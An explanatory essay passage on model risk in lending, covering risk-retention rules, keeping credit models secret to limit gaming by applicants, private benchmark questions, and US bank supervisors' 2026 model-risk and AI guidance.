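| What the lender keeps | Its loss with screening | Its loss without screening | Gain from screening |
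|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of every layer | $175 | $300 | $125 |
| The bottom layer, worth 5% of the pool | $3,500 | $5,000 | $1,500 |

In the earlier example of a thousand identical loan files, screening cost $2,000, so neither arrangement would have given the lender enough reason to pay for it. Holding the bottom layer comes much closer, but once losses have wiped that layer out, the lender no longer cares about further losses.

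The rule barely affected ordinary home loans. Regulators exempted pools of "qualified" mortgages, whose lenders must check the borrower's ability to repay and avoid certain risky terms. They also accepted the guarantees of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in place of the 5 percent. The most useful evidence therefore comes from loans on shops, offices and other commercial buildings. In *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, Furfine (2020) found that loans sold under the rule looked safer, with lower loan-to-value ratios and more income to cover their payments, but had higher interest rates.

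These improvements are all in hard information, which investors could see anyway, so they don't show that lenders went back to gathering information missing from the files. In commercial deals, the rule also allows up to two outside investors to hold the bottom layer instead, if they review every loan themselves. That might help in a different way, by bringing back the kind of sceptical buyer that CDO managers replaced in the subprime market.

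An AI company could do something similar by tying its fee to results. A firm that sells a hiring model might receive part of its payment only if the new employees are still doing well after a year. This would give the firm a reason to find out what its model overlooks. But it would also give the firm a reason to game the measure by recommending people who are likely to stay, whether or not they are the best at the job.

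### Hiding the model

The easiest response to gaming is to keep a model's inputs and weights secret, which a lender can do immediately and without an experiment. People can still learn from the model's decisions, so secrecy works best in the short term, against people who get few chances to try again. It works poorly when former employees sell advice.

Secrecy can also make the model less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) shows how this can happen when people have to guess at the rule. Suppose a bank expects every borrower to raise her score by 20 points, so it sets its minimum at 640 to accept people whose honest score is at least 620. If it publishes the rule, a borrower at 625 raises her score to 645 and gets the loan. If it keeps the rule secret, she may do nothing, and the bank will reject a customer it wanted. Meanwhile, her neighbour at 615 learns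 the rule from a cousin at the bank and, with a little extra help, reaches 640, so the bank ends up selecting for connections.

Many people also change their behaviour for the better when they know what a model measures. A borrower who pays off a credit card to raise her score becomes a safer borrower. Keeping the criteria secret discourages such improvements as well as cheating. American law also limits secrecy in lending, since lenders generally have to give rejected applicants the main reasons. And secrecy can't prevent people from reacting to the mere presence of an AI, a reaction that Goergen and colleagues observed.

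Hiding the particular cases is often better than hiding the rule. Benchmark designers can publish exactly what they measure and keep the questions private, just as a school publishes its syllabus but not the exam. Developers then have to improve the skill being tested to raise their score, at least until they have seen enough questions to recognize the style, so someone has to keep writing new questions.

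### What bank supervisors ask for

American bank supervisors were dealing with model risk before most AI regulators existed. From 2011, their main guidance was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

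Under the new guidance, monitoring after deployment means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, activities, clients, data or market conditions may have changed. Banks should also compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. If the gap exceeds the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, refit or rebuild the model. The 2011 letter was more demanding. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary, notes that the revision drops the annual review and much of the detail on monitoring.

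A bank that followed this advice would notice many of the errors described here, but would not necessarily learn their causes. The passages on monitoring treat changes in clients and markets as external to the model, and include no advice to check whether the model caused them. This omission matters because comparing outputs with outcomes can't show whether a prediction helped cause the outcome it predicted.

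The guidance partly addresses shared errors. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies want each bank to consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, but only for the models within that bank. If fifty banks buy the same score from the same supplier, each can manage its own risk well and they can still all go wrong at the same time.

The guidance's definition of a model leaves out fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, thinks this narrower definition is meant to reduce the number of systems the guidance covers. A credit score is clearly a model under this definition, but a rule that sends everyone below 620 to an interview might not be. The score and the rule together changed how lenders behaved around 620.

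The guidance covers other kinds of AI model but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both too new and fast-changing to include, and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls. The boundary is less clear in practice. CNA reported in June 2026, in *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, relying on existing frameworks that include the one for model risk.

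On November 4, 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence and does not refer to machines smarter than people. The framework is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents, and tells examiners to judge a system by the harm it could do, not its sophistication (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can move money may need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new duties for banks.

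Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the OCC's view that testing a system once may not be enough if its behaviour can change. Performance monitoring is one of the framework's sixteen components. The changes Steptoe lists are all changes to the system itself: model updates, different prompts, and modifications by outside suppliers. But a lending agent could stay the same for two years while borrowers learned what to tell it, and a check for updates would not detect this.

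More guidance may follow. When the OCC announced the April revision, it also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and said the three agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI. The agencies could ask whether banks store each prediction with the decision that followed it, and whether any bank has compared customers who were assessed by a new model with customers who weren't. Banks that keep such records could report results on fraud alerts within months and on loans within a few years.
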